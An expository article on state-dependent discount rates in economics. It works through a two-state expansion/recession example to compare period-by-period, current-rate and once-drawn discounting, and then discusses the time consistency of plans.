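# State-dependent discount rates: exponential discounting when patience varies with economic conditions

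## Exponential discounting, economic states and the running example

A state-dependent discount rate is a measure of impatience that varies with economic conditions, such as between an expansion and a recession. Discounting a benefit means giving it less weight because it comes later. Under exponential discounting, the standard model in economics, each further year of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion, whatever the economic conditions. A person with a state-dependent rate also discounts exponentially while the economy stays in one condition, but the proportion changes when the condition does. This matters to a household deciding how much to save, or a government deciding whether to pay now for a flood barrier that will last fifty years. If patience changes with the business cycle, a plan that looked right in an expansion may look wrong in a recession, depending on exactly how the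 rate enters the calculation.

### Discounted utility and present value

Economists use the word utility for a number that measures how well a person fares in a given period. Write u(c) for the utility of consuming an amount c in one year. The discounted utility of a plan that runs from this year (year 0) onwards is then

U = u(c₀) + β·u(c₁) + β²·u(c₂) + β³·u(c₃) + …

The discount factor β is the weight, usually below 1, that the person puts today on a unit of utility one year later. The discounting is called exponential because the length of the delay is the exponent on β. With β = 0.97, a plan that yields 10 units of utility this year and in each of the next two years is worth 10 + 9.7 + 9.409 = 29.109 units today.

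The discount rate, 1/β − 1, expresses the discount factor β as a yearly percentage. A factor of 0.97 corresponds to a rate of 1/0.97 − 1 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1% a year. A higher rate means a lower factor and less patience.

The present value of a future payoff is the amount today that the person regards as equally good. At β = 0.97, a payoff of 100 units in ten years has a present value of 100 × 0.97¹⁰ = 73.7. At β = 0.90, a discount rate of 11.1%, the same payoff has a present value of 34.9. The proportional gap widens with the horizon. One unit a year for ever, starting today, has a present value of 1/(1 − β), or 33.3 units at β = 0.97 and 10 units at β = 0.90.

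The formula also assumes that utilities add up and that a year's utility depends only on that year's consumption. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the field, point out that both assumptions are restrictive. Adding utilities rules out preferring a steady sequence of utilities to an uneven one with the same discounted total. And if utility in each period depends only on consumption in that period, a diner's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight cannot depend on having eaten Italian last night. Making β depend on the state of the economy keeps both assumptions and drops only the requirement that β be constant.

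### Why economists made the factor constant

The constant discount factor dates from 1937, when the American economist Paul Samuelson published a five-page article called "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Its main aim was to measure utility, and *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, a later study of the article, treats the discounting formula as something Samuelson arrived at on the way to a unique measure. Samuelson did want a formula for any number of periods, since the diagrams then in use were hard to extend beyond two. But he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utilities, and he disavowed any connection with welfare. Economists still adopted the formula almost at once, both to describe behaviour and to judge public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to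 compound interest, not to empirical research.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, later gave discounting a firmer basis. He started from a person's ranking of consumption plans with no final date and showed that a few simple postulates about the ranking imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restated the argument and corrected the original postulates, which had unintentionally required utility to be bounded. The two main conditions are that the trade-off between this year and next does not depend on consumption in later years, and that preferences are stationary, meaning that today's ranking of two dated payoffs does not change when both are delayed equally. Bleichrodt and colleagues add some technical conditions, for example that a sufficiently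 remote future hardly affects the ranking, and prove that a person meets all the conditions if and only if they rank plans by discounted utility with one constant factor between 0 and 1.

So a constant β is equivalent to a set of conditions on choice, and anyone who wants β to vary has to give up at least one of them. That is a real drawback, but it is not evidence about how people behave, and Koopmans did not argue that the model was psychologically plausible. A constant factor also "significantly simplifies the analysis", as Jaśkiewicz, Matkowski and Nowak (2011) remark in *On Variable Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, because a standard mathematical theorem then gives the best plan more or less directly.

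### What earlier writers expected

Economists before Samuelson assumed that impatience varies with circumstances. In *The Positive Theory of Capital*, the Austrian economist Eugen von Boehm-Bawerk wrote that a peasant after a bad harvest, an artisan with illness in the family and a starving labourer all value a shilling now far above a shilling later. As proof, he cited the usurious terms on which such people borrow. He also argued that people underestimate their future wants because of poor imagination, weak will and the thought that life is short. He added that the size of this error differs "even in the same individual at different times".

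Irving Fisher treated the dependence systematically in *The Theory of Interest* (1930). For a given person, impatience varies with the size of the expected income, its distribution over time and its riskiness. Impatience is higher when income is small or expected to grow. It is lower when income is about to shrink, and can even be negative. The owner of a strawberry patch, for example, might give up two boxes in season for one box next winter. Risk can raise or lower impatience. A misfortune that people believe to be temporary, such as a strike or a war, makes present income more precious, whereas doubts about the distant future encourage saving. Fisher illustrated the scale of these effects with a table of rough, invented rates. For someone of middling character, the rate is 2% when income is large, declining and secure, and 10% when it is small, growing and risky.

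Much of this, however, comes from differences in consumption between years rather than from variation in β. Fisher measured impatience by how much more a person wants an extra unit of goods now than next year, which depends on how much the person already has in each year as well as on β. Suppose utility is logarithmic, so that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c, and β is always 0.97. Someone who consumes 80 this year and expects to consume 100 next year will give up (1/80) ÷ (0.97 × 1/100) = 1.29 units next year for one unit now. By Fisher's measure, this person's impatience is 29%. The discount rate in the formula is still 3.1%, and the rest comes from this year's shortage, as it does for the peasant with the bad harvest.

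Two of their observations do concern β itself. Fisher thought that poverty also has an irrational effect, weakening foresight and self-control, and Boehm-Bawerk thought that people underestimate their future wants, which is a discount on utility itself. But Boehm-Bawerk attributed changes in this underestimation within one person to temperament and mood, and did not connect them with economic conditions. The older literature is therefore weaker support for a β that follows the business cycle than its examples suggest.

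### Three quantities called "discount rate"

The same ambiguity runs through the modern literature, where "discount rate" can mean any of three things.

Pure time preference is the rate at which people discount utility merely because it comes later, which is 1/β − 1 in the formula above. Frederick and colleagues reserve the term "time preference" for this and use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty. Pure time preference is the main subject here, and "discount rate" without a qualifier refers to it.

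The market's required return is the expected return at which investors are willing to hold an asset. It depends partly on impatience and partly on growth. If consumption rises by 2% a year, the person with logarithmic utility and β = 0.97 will make a riskless loan only at a return of 1.02/0.97 − 1 = 5.2% or more. Investors usually want an additional premium to hold a risky asset. The required return is also not any one person's rate because, as Fisher explained, impatient people borrow and patient people lend until their marginal rates converge.

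In *Discount Rates*, Cochrane (2011) means this required return when he writes that discount rates vary over time; he treats "discount rate", "risk premium" and "expected return" as synonyms. In American data for 1947 to 2009, he found that when the dividend yield on stocks (dividends divided by price) was one percentage point higher, the return over the following year was nearly four points higher on average. The expected return implied by that relation has a standard deviation of about five and a half points, nearly as large as the average premium on stocks of around 6%. Expected returns are high in bad times, when consumption and investment are low and unemployment is high. Investors who grew more afraid of losses would demand higher returns even if β were unchanged, so this pattern does not prove that people become less patient in recessions.

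A hurdle rate is the minimum return that a firm or government requires before it approves a project. It is a decision rule and need not match anyone's patience. A project that costs 100 today and pays 110 for certain in a year returns 10%, so a firm with a hurdle rate of 12% will reject it. The firm will do so even if its owners have a discount factor of 0.97 and linear utility, and so value the payoff at 0.97 × 110 = 106.7, which is more than the project costs. Managers may also leave a hurdle rate unchanged for years while market returns change. Hurdle rates and market returns become relevant when the subject turns to investment and project appraisal.

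### Two states and one household

To let β vary, we need to describe how the economy changes. The simplest description is a Markov chain, a random process that moves among a fixed list of states, where the probabilities for next year depend only on this year's state. In this model, an expansion in its seventh year is no more likely to end than one in its first. This is a simplification, but it lets us forecast from the current state alone.

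The running example has two states and one household, whose discount factor depends on the state it is in.

| State this year | Discount factor β | Discount rate | Chance of expansion next year | Chance of recession next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.97 | 3.1% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Recession | 0.90 | 11.1% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The example assumes greater impatience in recession, but researchers disagree even about whether patience rises or falls in a recession.

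Utility is linear unless noted otherwise, so one unit of money always brings one unit of utility. This assumption is deliberately unrealistic. It makes an extra unit worth the same in a bad year as in a good one, which removes the shortage effect in Fisher's examples. Any difference between the household's choices in expansions and recessions must then come from the discount factor.

Suppose the household can take 100 now or 105 in a year. The later payment has a present value of 0.97 × 105 = 101.85 in an expansion, so the household waits, but only 0.90 × 105 = 94.5 in a recession, so it takes the 100. The smallest payment next year that would make it wait is about 103.1 in an expansion and 111.1 in a recession.

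The transition probabilities determine how long each state lasts on average. An expansion ends with probability 0.15 each year, so it lasts an average of 1/0.15 = 6.7 years. A recession lasts an average of 1/0.40 = 2.5 years. In the long run, moves out of expansion must balance moves into it. If p is the share of years in expansion, then 0.15p = 0.40(1 − p), which gives p = 0.727. Averaged over many years, the household's one-year factor is 0.951, a rate of about 5.2%. An economist who wanted a single constant β might well choose 0.951, although the household does not use that factor in either state.

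Forecasts further ahead add up the probabilities of each possible route. From an expansion, the chance of being in an expansion two years later is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.78; from a recession it is 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.58. After five years the two chances are 0.73 and 0.71. Today's state therefore predicts next year's state well but is almost no help in predicting the state five or more years ahead.

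The factors in the table determine the weight that the household puts on next year, but not the weight it puts on the year after. A household in recession has a 40% chance of being in an expansion next year, when its factor would be 0.97 instead of 0.90, and it might take that chance into account today in more than one way.

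## Three ways to make the discount rate depend on the state

A household in recession may expect the recession to end and discount later years partly according to the greater patience it will have then. It may instead discount the whole future according to its patience today. Or it may not yet know how patient it is, and expect to learn this from a single piece of news. Economists have formalised all three under names such as "state-dependent discounting", but the formulas give different weights to the same payoff.

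### Period-by-period discounting

The version common in macroeconomics and finance is period-by-period discounting, which weights a future payoff by the product of the discount factors of all the states passed through on the way to it. Stachurski and Zhang (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, give the general form. Write zₜ for the state in year t and β(zₜ) for the discount factor in that state. A unit of utility in year t then has a weight today of

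E[ β(z₀) × β(z₁) × … × β(zₜ₋₁) ]

Each factor discounts the payoff by one year. β(zₜ₋₁) converts a unit of utility in year t into its equivalent in year t − 1, and so on down to β(z₀), which converts from year 1 to today. The state in year t does not appear because its factor, β(zₜ), discounts from year t + 1 to year t. E denotes the expected value. The household knows today's state but not the later ones, so it calculates the product for every path the economy could take and averages the results, weighting each result by its probability.

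The discount factor for a payoff two years ahead depends on the state of the economy this year and next. If the economy is expanding now, it is still expanding next year with probability 0.85, and the discount factor is 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409. With probability 0.15 it is in recession next year, and the factor is 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873. The probability-weighted average is 0.931. If the economy is in recession now, the same calculation gives 0.90 × (0.40 × 0.97 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.835.

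If the payoff also depends on the state, the household has to multiply the weight by the payoff on each route before averaging. Suppose 100 units arrive in two years, but only if next year is a recession. If the economy is in an expansion today, that promise is worth 0.15 × 0.873 × 100 = 13.1. Multiplying the expected payoff of 15 by the average weight of 0.931 would give 14.0, which is too high because the payoff arrives only on the route with heavier discounting.

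Discounting here is exponential while the state stays the same, as in the standard model, so five years of unbroken expansion multiply the weight by 0.97⁵. The weights the household uses today do not follow an exponential curve, because the household allows for a change of state. If the economy is in an expansion today, the weights for the next three years are 0.970, 0.931 and 0.889, so the yearly drop grows from 3.0% to 4.5%.

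### Current-rate discounting

Under current-rate discounting, the household applies the discount factor of today's state to the whole future and replaces it when the state changes. Pirvu and Zhang (2013), in *Investment and Consumption with Regime-Switching Discount Rates*, use this rule for an investor who divides wealth between a stock, a bank account and consumption. Time is continuous in their model. An investor who is in state i at time t chooses the plan that maximises

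E[ ∫ e^(−ρᵢ(s−t)) U(c(s)) ds + e^(−ρᵢ(T−t)) U(X(T)) ]

where the integral runs over all dates s from t to the final date T. U(c(s)) is the utility of consumption at date s, and U(X(T)) is the utility of the wealth left at the end. The expression e^(−ρᵢ(s−t)) is the continuous-time version of βᵗ, with the delay s − t in the exponent. The rate ρᵢ equals −ln β, which for the household in the running example is 3.0% in an expansion and 10.5% in a recession.

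The defining feature of this specification is the subscript i, which refers to the state at t, the moment of decision, and stays the same for every later date s, even if the economy has changed state several times by then. The investor therefore treats only their own patience as permanent. The interest rate and the return and volatility of the stock also depend on the state, but the expectation accounts for their future movements.

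In the running example, a payoff two years ahead has a weight of 0.97² = 0.941 in an expansion and 0.90² = 0.810 in a recession. At any moment the weights follow an exponential curve, but the household switches to a different curve when the state changes.

A household that discounts this way need not be overlooking how a recession would affect it. In an expansion, it may know that a recession would make it impatient and still see no reason to defer to that impatience now, just as a person who sets an alarm clock disregards how much they will want to sleep in the morning. Under period-by-period discounting, the household does defer to its future impatience, because next year's state determines how much year 2 counts relative to year 1. This difference determines whether the household will still want to follow its plan after the state changes.

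Wheeler (2025), in *Function-coherent gambles*, writes a state-dependent weight in the same way, with a rate of 5% in an expansion and 15% in a recession. A payment of $1,000 due in one, three or five years is then worth $951, $861 or $779 in an expansion and $861, $638 or $472 in a recession. The formula contains no transition probabilities, so the five-year figures apply today's rate for all five years. The example also concerns a firm, and Wheeler's reason for the different rates is that capital is cheap in expansions and expensive in recessions. That is a reason for the market's required return to change, but it doesn't show whether anyone's pure time preference has changed.

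A person might also reset preferences other than the discount rate in this way. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, treat the general case, which includes wealth-dependent risk aversion and targets that move with the economy. In their formula, a future payoff depends on the state on both the date of the payoff and the date of evaluation. They point out that the decision-maker's objective then changes over time, even if discounting is exponential throughout.

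### A discount rate drawn once

A once-drawn discount rate is one that the household does not yet know, but will learn and then keep for good. Pennesi (2017), in *Uncertain discount and hyperbolic preferences*, proposed a model of this kind, uncertain discount expected utility. Imagine a person who is waiting to hear about a permanent job and who will be more patient with the job than without it. The value of a plan is

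V = Σ p(ω) × [ u(c₀) + δ(ω)·u(c₁) + δ(ω)²·u(c₂) + … ]

Here ω is a possible outcome, such as getting the job, p(ω) is the probability the person assigns to it, and δ(ω) is the discount factor in that outcome. The expression in square brackets is the ordinary exponential formula, which the person calculates for each outcome and then averages across outcomes. If consumption is the same in every outcome, the weight on year t is E[δ(ω)ᵗ], the average of the discount factors after raising each to the power t.

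To apply this model to the household, suppose that it does not know which state it is in, assigns the two states their long-run probabilities of 0.727 and 0.273, and will stay in whichever state it turns out to be in. The weight on year 2 is 0.727 × 0.97² + 0.273 × 0.90² = 0.905, compared with 0.904 if the factors are averaged before squaring. By year 10 the gap has widened to 0.631 against 0.604, because the patient state accounts for a growing share of the average. Until the household learns its factor, its discounting is not exponential, because it averages two different exponential curves. Once it knows its factor, it discounts exponentially.

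Recessions end, so this model fits the business cycle badly. It suits uncertainty that resolves only once, such as a medical diagnosis.

The three specifications drift apart as the delay grows. The table gives the weight today on one unit of utility.

| Specification | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period by period, from expansion | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.630 |
| Period by period, from recession | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.551 |
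| Current rate, in expansion | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.737 |
| Current rate, in recession | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.349 |
| Drawn once, before the draw | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.631 |

At ten years, today's state changes the weight by 0.08 under period-by-period discounting and by 0.39 under discounting at the current rate. The weights 0.630 and 0.631 are nearly equal by coincidence; at thirty years the two weights are 0.234 and 0.303.

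### When the household learns its factor

The figures for period-by-period discounting assume that the household knows, at the start of each year, the factor for discounting the next year. Stachurski and Zhang make this assumption for their main results. Alternatively, the factor can depend on next year's state, so the household must choose before it knows the factor. The one-year weight is then also an average, 0.9595 from an expansion and 0.928 from a recession, instead of 0.97 and 0.90. This small difference can change a decision. A household in an expansion that is offered 100 now or 104 in a year waits if it knows its factor (0.97 × 104 = 100.9) but takes the 100 if it does not (0.9595 × 104 = 99.8). QuantEcon's *Stochastic Discounting*, a textbook chapter, covers both conventions by letting the factor depend on the states at the start and end of the period.

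When a random shock makes consumption more desirable in some years than in others, nobody can know the discount factor between one year and the next until the second year arrives. In several macroeconomic models that Stachurski and Zhang discuss, the weight on year n is bⁿZₙ, where b is a constant and Zₙ is the shock. The implied discount factor between years t and t + 1 is b × Zₜ₊₁/Zₜ, which depends on the shock in year t + 1.

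Suppose b is 0.95 and Z is 1 in an expansion and 1.1 in a recession. The discount factor is 0.95 when the state stays the same from one year to the next, 1.045 on the way into a recession and 0.864 on the way out. With the transition probabilities of the running example, the expected one-year weight is 0.915 in a recession and 0.964 in an expansion. It is lower in a recession only because the household expects the recession to end. If both states lasted forever, both weights would be 0.95. In a model of this kind, the discount factor therefore varies with the state, but hard times in themselves do not make people impatient.

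Stachurski and Zhang prove that their main results on optimal plans hold under either timing if the expected product of the factors eventually falls below 1.

### How the factor moves over time

The simplest process draws the state independently each year, so every discount factor after today's enters at its mean. If the household drew its state each year with the long-run probabilities, a payoff two years ahead would have a weight of 0.97 × 0.951 = 0.922 in an expansion and 0.90 × 0.951 = 0.856 in a recession. The factor's spread around its mean does not affect the weight on later years.

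Variation does matter when similar years cluster, as in a Markov chain, because high factors then tend to be multiplied by other high factors. For an autoregressive factor, Stachurski and Zhang show that the average two-year product equals the square of the mean plus the variance times the correlation between consecutive years. The same holds for the household's two-state chain, where the correlation is 0.45 and the variance about 0.001, which raises the average two-year weight from 0.9042 to 0.9047. The effect is small here, but it grows with the horizon and with the persistence of the states.

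A Markov chain can also include discount factors above 1, which mean that people value next period's utility more than this period's. Macroeconomists use them to model episodes in which people want to save so much that the central bank's interest rate falls to zero. In Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo's model of government spending, which Stachurski and Zhang use as an example, the factor starts at 1.02, stays there each period with a probability of up to 0.82, and then drops permanently below 1.

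Many models let the factor take any value in a range by means of an autoregressive process, or AR(1):

zₜ₊₁ = ρ·zₜ + (1 − ρ)·μ + shock

Each period the variable z moves part of the way back towards its mean μ and receives a random shock. The closer the persistence ρ is to 1, the longer a deviation lasts. The discount factor can be z itself, a multiple of z, or the exponential of z, which is always positive. To solve such a model on a computer, researchers usually discretise it by replacing the range of z with a grid of values and a table of transition probabilities. The result is again a Markov chain, but with more states.

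The calibrations that Stachurski and Zhang collect describe quite different kinds of variation in the discount factor. In a study of wealth by Hubmer, Krusell and Smith, the factor has a mean of 0.944, a persistence of 0.992 and a grid of 15 values. A deviation takes about 86 periods to shrink by half, which resembles a lasting difference between families more than a business cycle. In a study of near-zero interest rates by Hills and colleagues, the persistence is 0.85 and a deviation halves in a little over four periods. The factor often exceeds 1, and QuantEcon gives its range on the grid as 0.95 to 1.04. Its standard deviation is about 0.012, compared with only 0.005 in the wealth study. The running example exaggerates the movement by comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.031.

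All these processes make patience depend on the current state alone. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from the objection that this leaves out habits and past experience. A household in its third year of recession may be less patient than one in its first. A modeller can capture this by splitting "recession" into several states, one for each year it has lasted. But if any feature of the past may matter, the number of states grows with the horizon, and the problem soon becomes very hard to solve.

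### How it differs from related kinds of discounting

Hyperbolic discounting makes the rate depend on the length of the delay. The weight on a payoff after t years is 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and more gently later. Wheeler gives the example of a manager with k = 0.5 who can take $1,000 now or $1,200 in a year. The later sum is worth 1,200/1.5 = $800, so the manager takes the $1,000. If both payments are delayed by another five years, they are worth 1,000/3.5 = $286 and 1,200/4 = $300, and the manager prefers to wait for the larger one.

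An experimenter can tell the two ideas apart by adding the same delay to both payoffs, in an expansion as well as in a recession. The hyperbolic manager becomes more willing to wait in both states. A household that discounts at the current rate gives the same answer at any delay, as long as the state at the time of asking is the same. If the household discounts period by period, the added delay makes it more willing to wait when asked in a recession and less willing when asked in an expansion. In a recession, it takes 100 now over 106 in a year, but it prefers 106 in six years to 100 in five, because by then the recession will probably be over. In an expansion, it would wait a year for 104 instead of taking 100 now, but it prefers 100 in five years to 104 in six. A researcher who ran this experiment only during a recession could easily mistake this household for a hyperbolic one.

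Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is harder to distinguish from state-dependent discounting. It applies one extra reduction to all later payoffs and otherwise discounts them exponentially. In another of Wheeler's examples, a household multiplies any later payoff by 0.7 and by a further 0.95 for each month of delay. It takes $100 today over $120 next month, but prefers $120 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve. A household whose state is drawn afresh each year has weights of the same shape during a recession: 0.90, then 0.90 × 0.951, then 0.90 × 0.951². In an expansion, however, this household discounts the coming year less than later ones, while the quasi-hyperbolic household still applies its extra reduction.

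A rate can also follow the calendar alone. For example, a household's discount factor might be 0.97 until 2030 and 0.90 from then on, whatever happens to the economy. We can test for this by comparing the same year in an expanding economy and in one in recession. This household makes the same choices in both.

Drouhin (2020), in *Non-stationary additive utility and time consistency*, proves for a wide class of utility functions that plans stay consistent if and only if the discount rate does not depend on the date of the decision, though it may depend on the date of consumption. The distinction matters because writers often blame variation in the rate for inconsistent plans. For example, Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, summarise the economist Robert Strotz's early work too broadly, as showing that discount rates that vary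 over time make preferences inconsistent.

Even a hyperbolic curve can satisfy this condition, as Drouhin (2009) had already pointed out in *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent*. Suppose the weight is 1/(1 + 0.5s), where s is the number of years since 2026, not since the moment of choice. The weight on 2032 relative to 2031 is then 3.5/4, whenever the person compares them. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo show that, mathematically, non-exponential discounting becomes a special case of state-dependent preferences if the state includes a clock. But a clock runs at the same speed in booms and recessions, so including one adds nothing to the economic idea that conditions change patience.

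With Uzawa preferences, named after the economist Hirofumi Uzawa, the discount factor depends on the person's own consumption. Jaśkiewicz and colleagues give the formula as (u + r)·e^(−w), where u is this period's utility, r is the value of everything that follows, and w is a positive number that depends on the person's situation and choices. Someone with these preferences must consider how consumption today affects the weight on the whole future. If consuming 100 instead of 80 lowers the factor from 0.97 to 0.95, and the future is worth 1,000 units, the lower factor alone reduces its discounted value by 20 units. The household in the running example does not have to consider this effect, because it cannot choose the state of the economy.

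If an Uzawa consumer wins the lottery during an expansion and spends the money, the consumer's discount factor changes. A state-dependent household's factor would stay at 0.97 after the same win, because the economy is still in an expansion. In an intermediate version, the factor depends on average consumption across the economy. No single household can affect that average, so each household treats it as another state.

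Economists often adopt Uzawa preferences for technical reasons. In the standard model of a small economy that borrows abroad, the long-run outcome depends on where the economy started. *Closing Small Open Economy Models* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2002) compares several modifications that remove this dependence, including an Uzawa-type discount factor. The use of Uzawa preferences in such models is therefore not evidence that patience varies with consumption.

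A changing risk of death also lowers the weight on later years. Someone with a factor of 0.97 and a yearly risk of death of 7.2% gives next year a weight of 0.97 × 0.928 = 0.90, the same as the household's factor in a recession. This person and the household would make the same choices about their own consumption over the coming year, but their choices can differ when the payoff goes to someone else. If parents care about their children as much as about themselves, impatience is a reason to discount a sum that the children will receive in ten years, but the parents' own risk of death is not.

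Pennesi's model can represent one kind of mortality risk directly, as a random draw in which one outcome has a discount factor of zero. For example, suppose a patient faces an operation with a 90% chance of survival and will have a discount factor of 0.97 a year afterwards. The patient puts a weight of 1 on a payoff before the operation, 0.9 × 0.97 on one next year and 0.9 × 0.97² on one the year after. These weights are quasi-hyperbolic, although the patient has no self-control problem. Pennesi shows that the bias towards the present disappears when the immediate payoff is also uncertain. If the patient's immediate payoff comes later this year, after the operation, its weight is 0.9, and the weight falls by 3% between this year and next, as it does between any two later years.

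## When plans survive a change of state

In an expansion, a household considers a choice between 100 next year and 106 the year after, and intends to wait for the 106. A recession then begins, and the household takes the 100. Whether it broke its plan or followed it exactly depends on how the discount rate enters the calculation.

### Three properties of a ranking

Economists had come to confuse stationarity with time consistency, as Drouhin complains. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated them using a third property, time invariance. In Halevy's setup, a person ranks dated payments separately at each decision date, so the rankings in year 0 and year 1 may disagree. Here (x, s) is a payment of x in year s, and ~ means indifference. Each property requires that one judgement hold if and only if another does, for all amounts x and y, years t and t′, and delays a and b.

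| Property | This judgement holds | exactly when this one does | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | In year t: (x, t + a) ~ (y, t + b) | In year t: (x, t′ + a) ~ (y, t′ + b) | Payment dates |
| Time invariance | In year t: (x, t + a) ~ (y, t + b) | In year t′: (x, t′ + a) ~ (y, t′ + b) | Payment dates and date of judgement |
| Time consistency | In year t: (x, t + a) ~ (y, t + b) | In year t′: (x, t + a) ~ (y, t + b) | Date of judgement |

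Stationarity concerns a person's preferences at one moment. Time invariance compares those preferences with the same person's preferences at a later moment, with delays measured from the present each time. Time consistency makes the same comparison but keeps the calendar dates fixed. If it holds, the person never has a reason to drop a plan merely because time has passed. These properties extend from indifference to strict preference if people prefer more money to less and prefer to receive it sooner.

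Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third. The proof needs only three questions about the same two amounts:

- A: In year t, is x at t + a as good as y at t + b?
- B: In year t′, is x at t′ + a as good as y at t′ + b?
- C: In year t, is x at t′ + a as good as y at t′ + b?

Under stationarity, A and C have the same answer, since they differ only in the payment dates. Under time invariance, A and B have the same answer. Under time consistency, B and C have the same answer, since they concern the same calendar dates and differ only in the year of judgement. If two of these pairs agree, so does the third.

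Nobody can therefore satisfy exactly two of the properties. Halevy points out that most earlier research assumed time invariance. Under that assumption, a person is time-consistent if and only if their ranking is stationary, so an experimenter could look for inconsistency by testing stationarity on a single day. This test fails for anyone whose patience changes with the economy, because their preferences are not time-invariant.

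*Time consistency and stationarity*, by the philosopher Schwarz, gives an everyday example of preferences that are consistent but not stationary. A person likes an occasional glass of wine, but not one every day. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but know they will have some in nine days. They may well prefer wine to no wine today, and no wine to wine in ten days. This violates stationarity, yet when the tenth day comes, the person still agrees with the earlier judgement. Time invariance fails too, because having wine today is a different option when they had a glass yesterday. A recession can similarly change the circumstances in which the household makes the same choice.

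Even without uncertainty, preferences can also be time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant when discount factors multiply from year to year. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) treats a group of this kind, whose yearly factors change over time. If βₜ is the weight on year t as seen from year 0, the group discounts from year t + τ back to year t by the ratio βₜ₊τ/βₜ.

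### Consistency when the future is uncertain

Halevy's definitions apply to rankings of sure payments, and Halevy deliberately leaves open what random process might lie behind them. But a household that lives through a business cycle learns something between one decision and the next. Drouhin defines time consistency "in the absence of any new information" and leaves uncertainty out of the model because a rational person revises a plan whenever news arrives, so a change of plan under uncertainty is no longer a sign of inconsistency.

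*Dynamic preference foundations of expected exponentially-discounted utility* (Webb, 2023) gives an example of such a revision. On Monday, a business owner orders stock from a supplier who is equally likely to deliver on Tuesday or Friday. Tuesday passes without a delivery, so the goods will certainly come on Friday. A cheaper supplier can deliver on Thursday, and the owner switches. The owner's preferences have not changed since Monday, and the owner could have planned then to switch if nothing came on Tuesday.

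The test therefore applies to the contingent plan, which specifies an action for each state that may occur. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) calls preferences time-inconsistent if the best action for some future date and state depends on the person's situation when making the plan. A household that takes the 100 in a recession passes this test if it had always planned to do so, but fails if it had planned to wait even in a recession.

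The standard definition of time-consistent preferences comes from *The Structure of Intertemporal Preferences under Uncertainty and Time Consistent Plans* (Donaldson and Johnsen, 1985). *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) states a version of it for trees, in which each branch is one way that events can unfold. If two plans differ only in what happens after one event, a person who prefers one of the plans before the event must still prefer it once the event has occurred.

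Halevy's theorem extends to some kinds of risk. Webb shows that any two of the three properties, suitably strengthened, still imply the third for people who disregard outcomes that were once possible but did not happen. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) applies the same reasoning to payments that arrive after a random delay. In both cases, however, the person has one ranking for each date. The household in the running example has one ranking in an expansion and another in a recession, so its plans have to be checked directly.

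### Current-rate discounting

A household that discounts at the current rate has a stationary ranking in each state, because delaying two payoffs equally lowers their weights in the same proportion. By Halevy's theorem, its preferences are then time invariant if and only if they are time consistent.

As long as the expansion lasts, the household applies the same weights to the same delays every year. Its preferences are time-invariant, and therefore time-consistent, so it keeps to its plan. When a recession arrives, the weights change, so time invariance fails, and time consistency fails with it. In the expansion, the household valued a unit in year 2 at 0.97 of a unit in year 1. Once year 1 turns out to be a recession, it values that unit at only 0.90. It now takes 100 at once, although in the expansion it would have waited a year for 105.

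A change of state affects only some plans. The household reverses a choice between 100 and a payment one year later only if the later payment is between 103.1 and 111.1. In either state, it takes the 100 if the later payment is below this range and waits if it is above. Kubler and colleagues make the general point that consistency depends jointly on preferences and the available options. The range widens quickly as the gap between the payments grows. If they are ten years apart, the household's choice depends on the state for any later payment between about 136 and 287. Plans with distant benefits, such as the flood barrier, are therefore much more vulnerable to a switch than plans that pay off within a year or two.

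When the expansion returns, so does the original ranking. By then, however, the household may have spent the money.

### Why period-by-period plans hold

Under period-by-period discounting, contingent plans survive every change of state. Let h be a history, a list of the states from year 0 to year t. Let P(h) be its probability as judged in year 0, and B(h) the product of the discount factors along it, β(z₀) × … × β(zₜ₋₁). Let c and d be two contingent plans that differ only in what they prescribe after h.

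Calculate the value of each plan in year 0 and subtract one from the other. The terms for years before t cancel, and so do the terms for all other histories, because the plans agree there. Each term that remains belongs to a path that begins with h. The probability of such a path is P(h) times the probability of the rest of the path given h. The weight on a payoff in year s is B(h) times the product of the factors from year t to year s − 1. Both P(h) and B(h) therefore appear in every remaining term, and they can be taken outside the bracket:

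V₀(c) − V₀(d) = P(h) × B(h) × [ Vₕ(c) − Vₕ(d) ]

Vₕ is the value the household calculates once h has occurred. Since P(h) and B(h) are positive, the two differences have the same sign. The household therefore prefers c to d after h if and only if it preferred c to d in year 0, as consistency for contingent plans requires.

An optimal plan therefore stays optimal. If the household found a better continuation after h, it could have included that continuation in the plan at the start and gained P(h) × B(h) times the improvement, so the original plan would not have been optimal. The argument assumes that the values are finite and that the household updates its probabilities correctly when it observes the state. The discount factors don't have to be below 1 or follow a Markov chain. B(h) can be any positive number, because it multiplies the value of every continuation of h equally.

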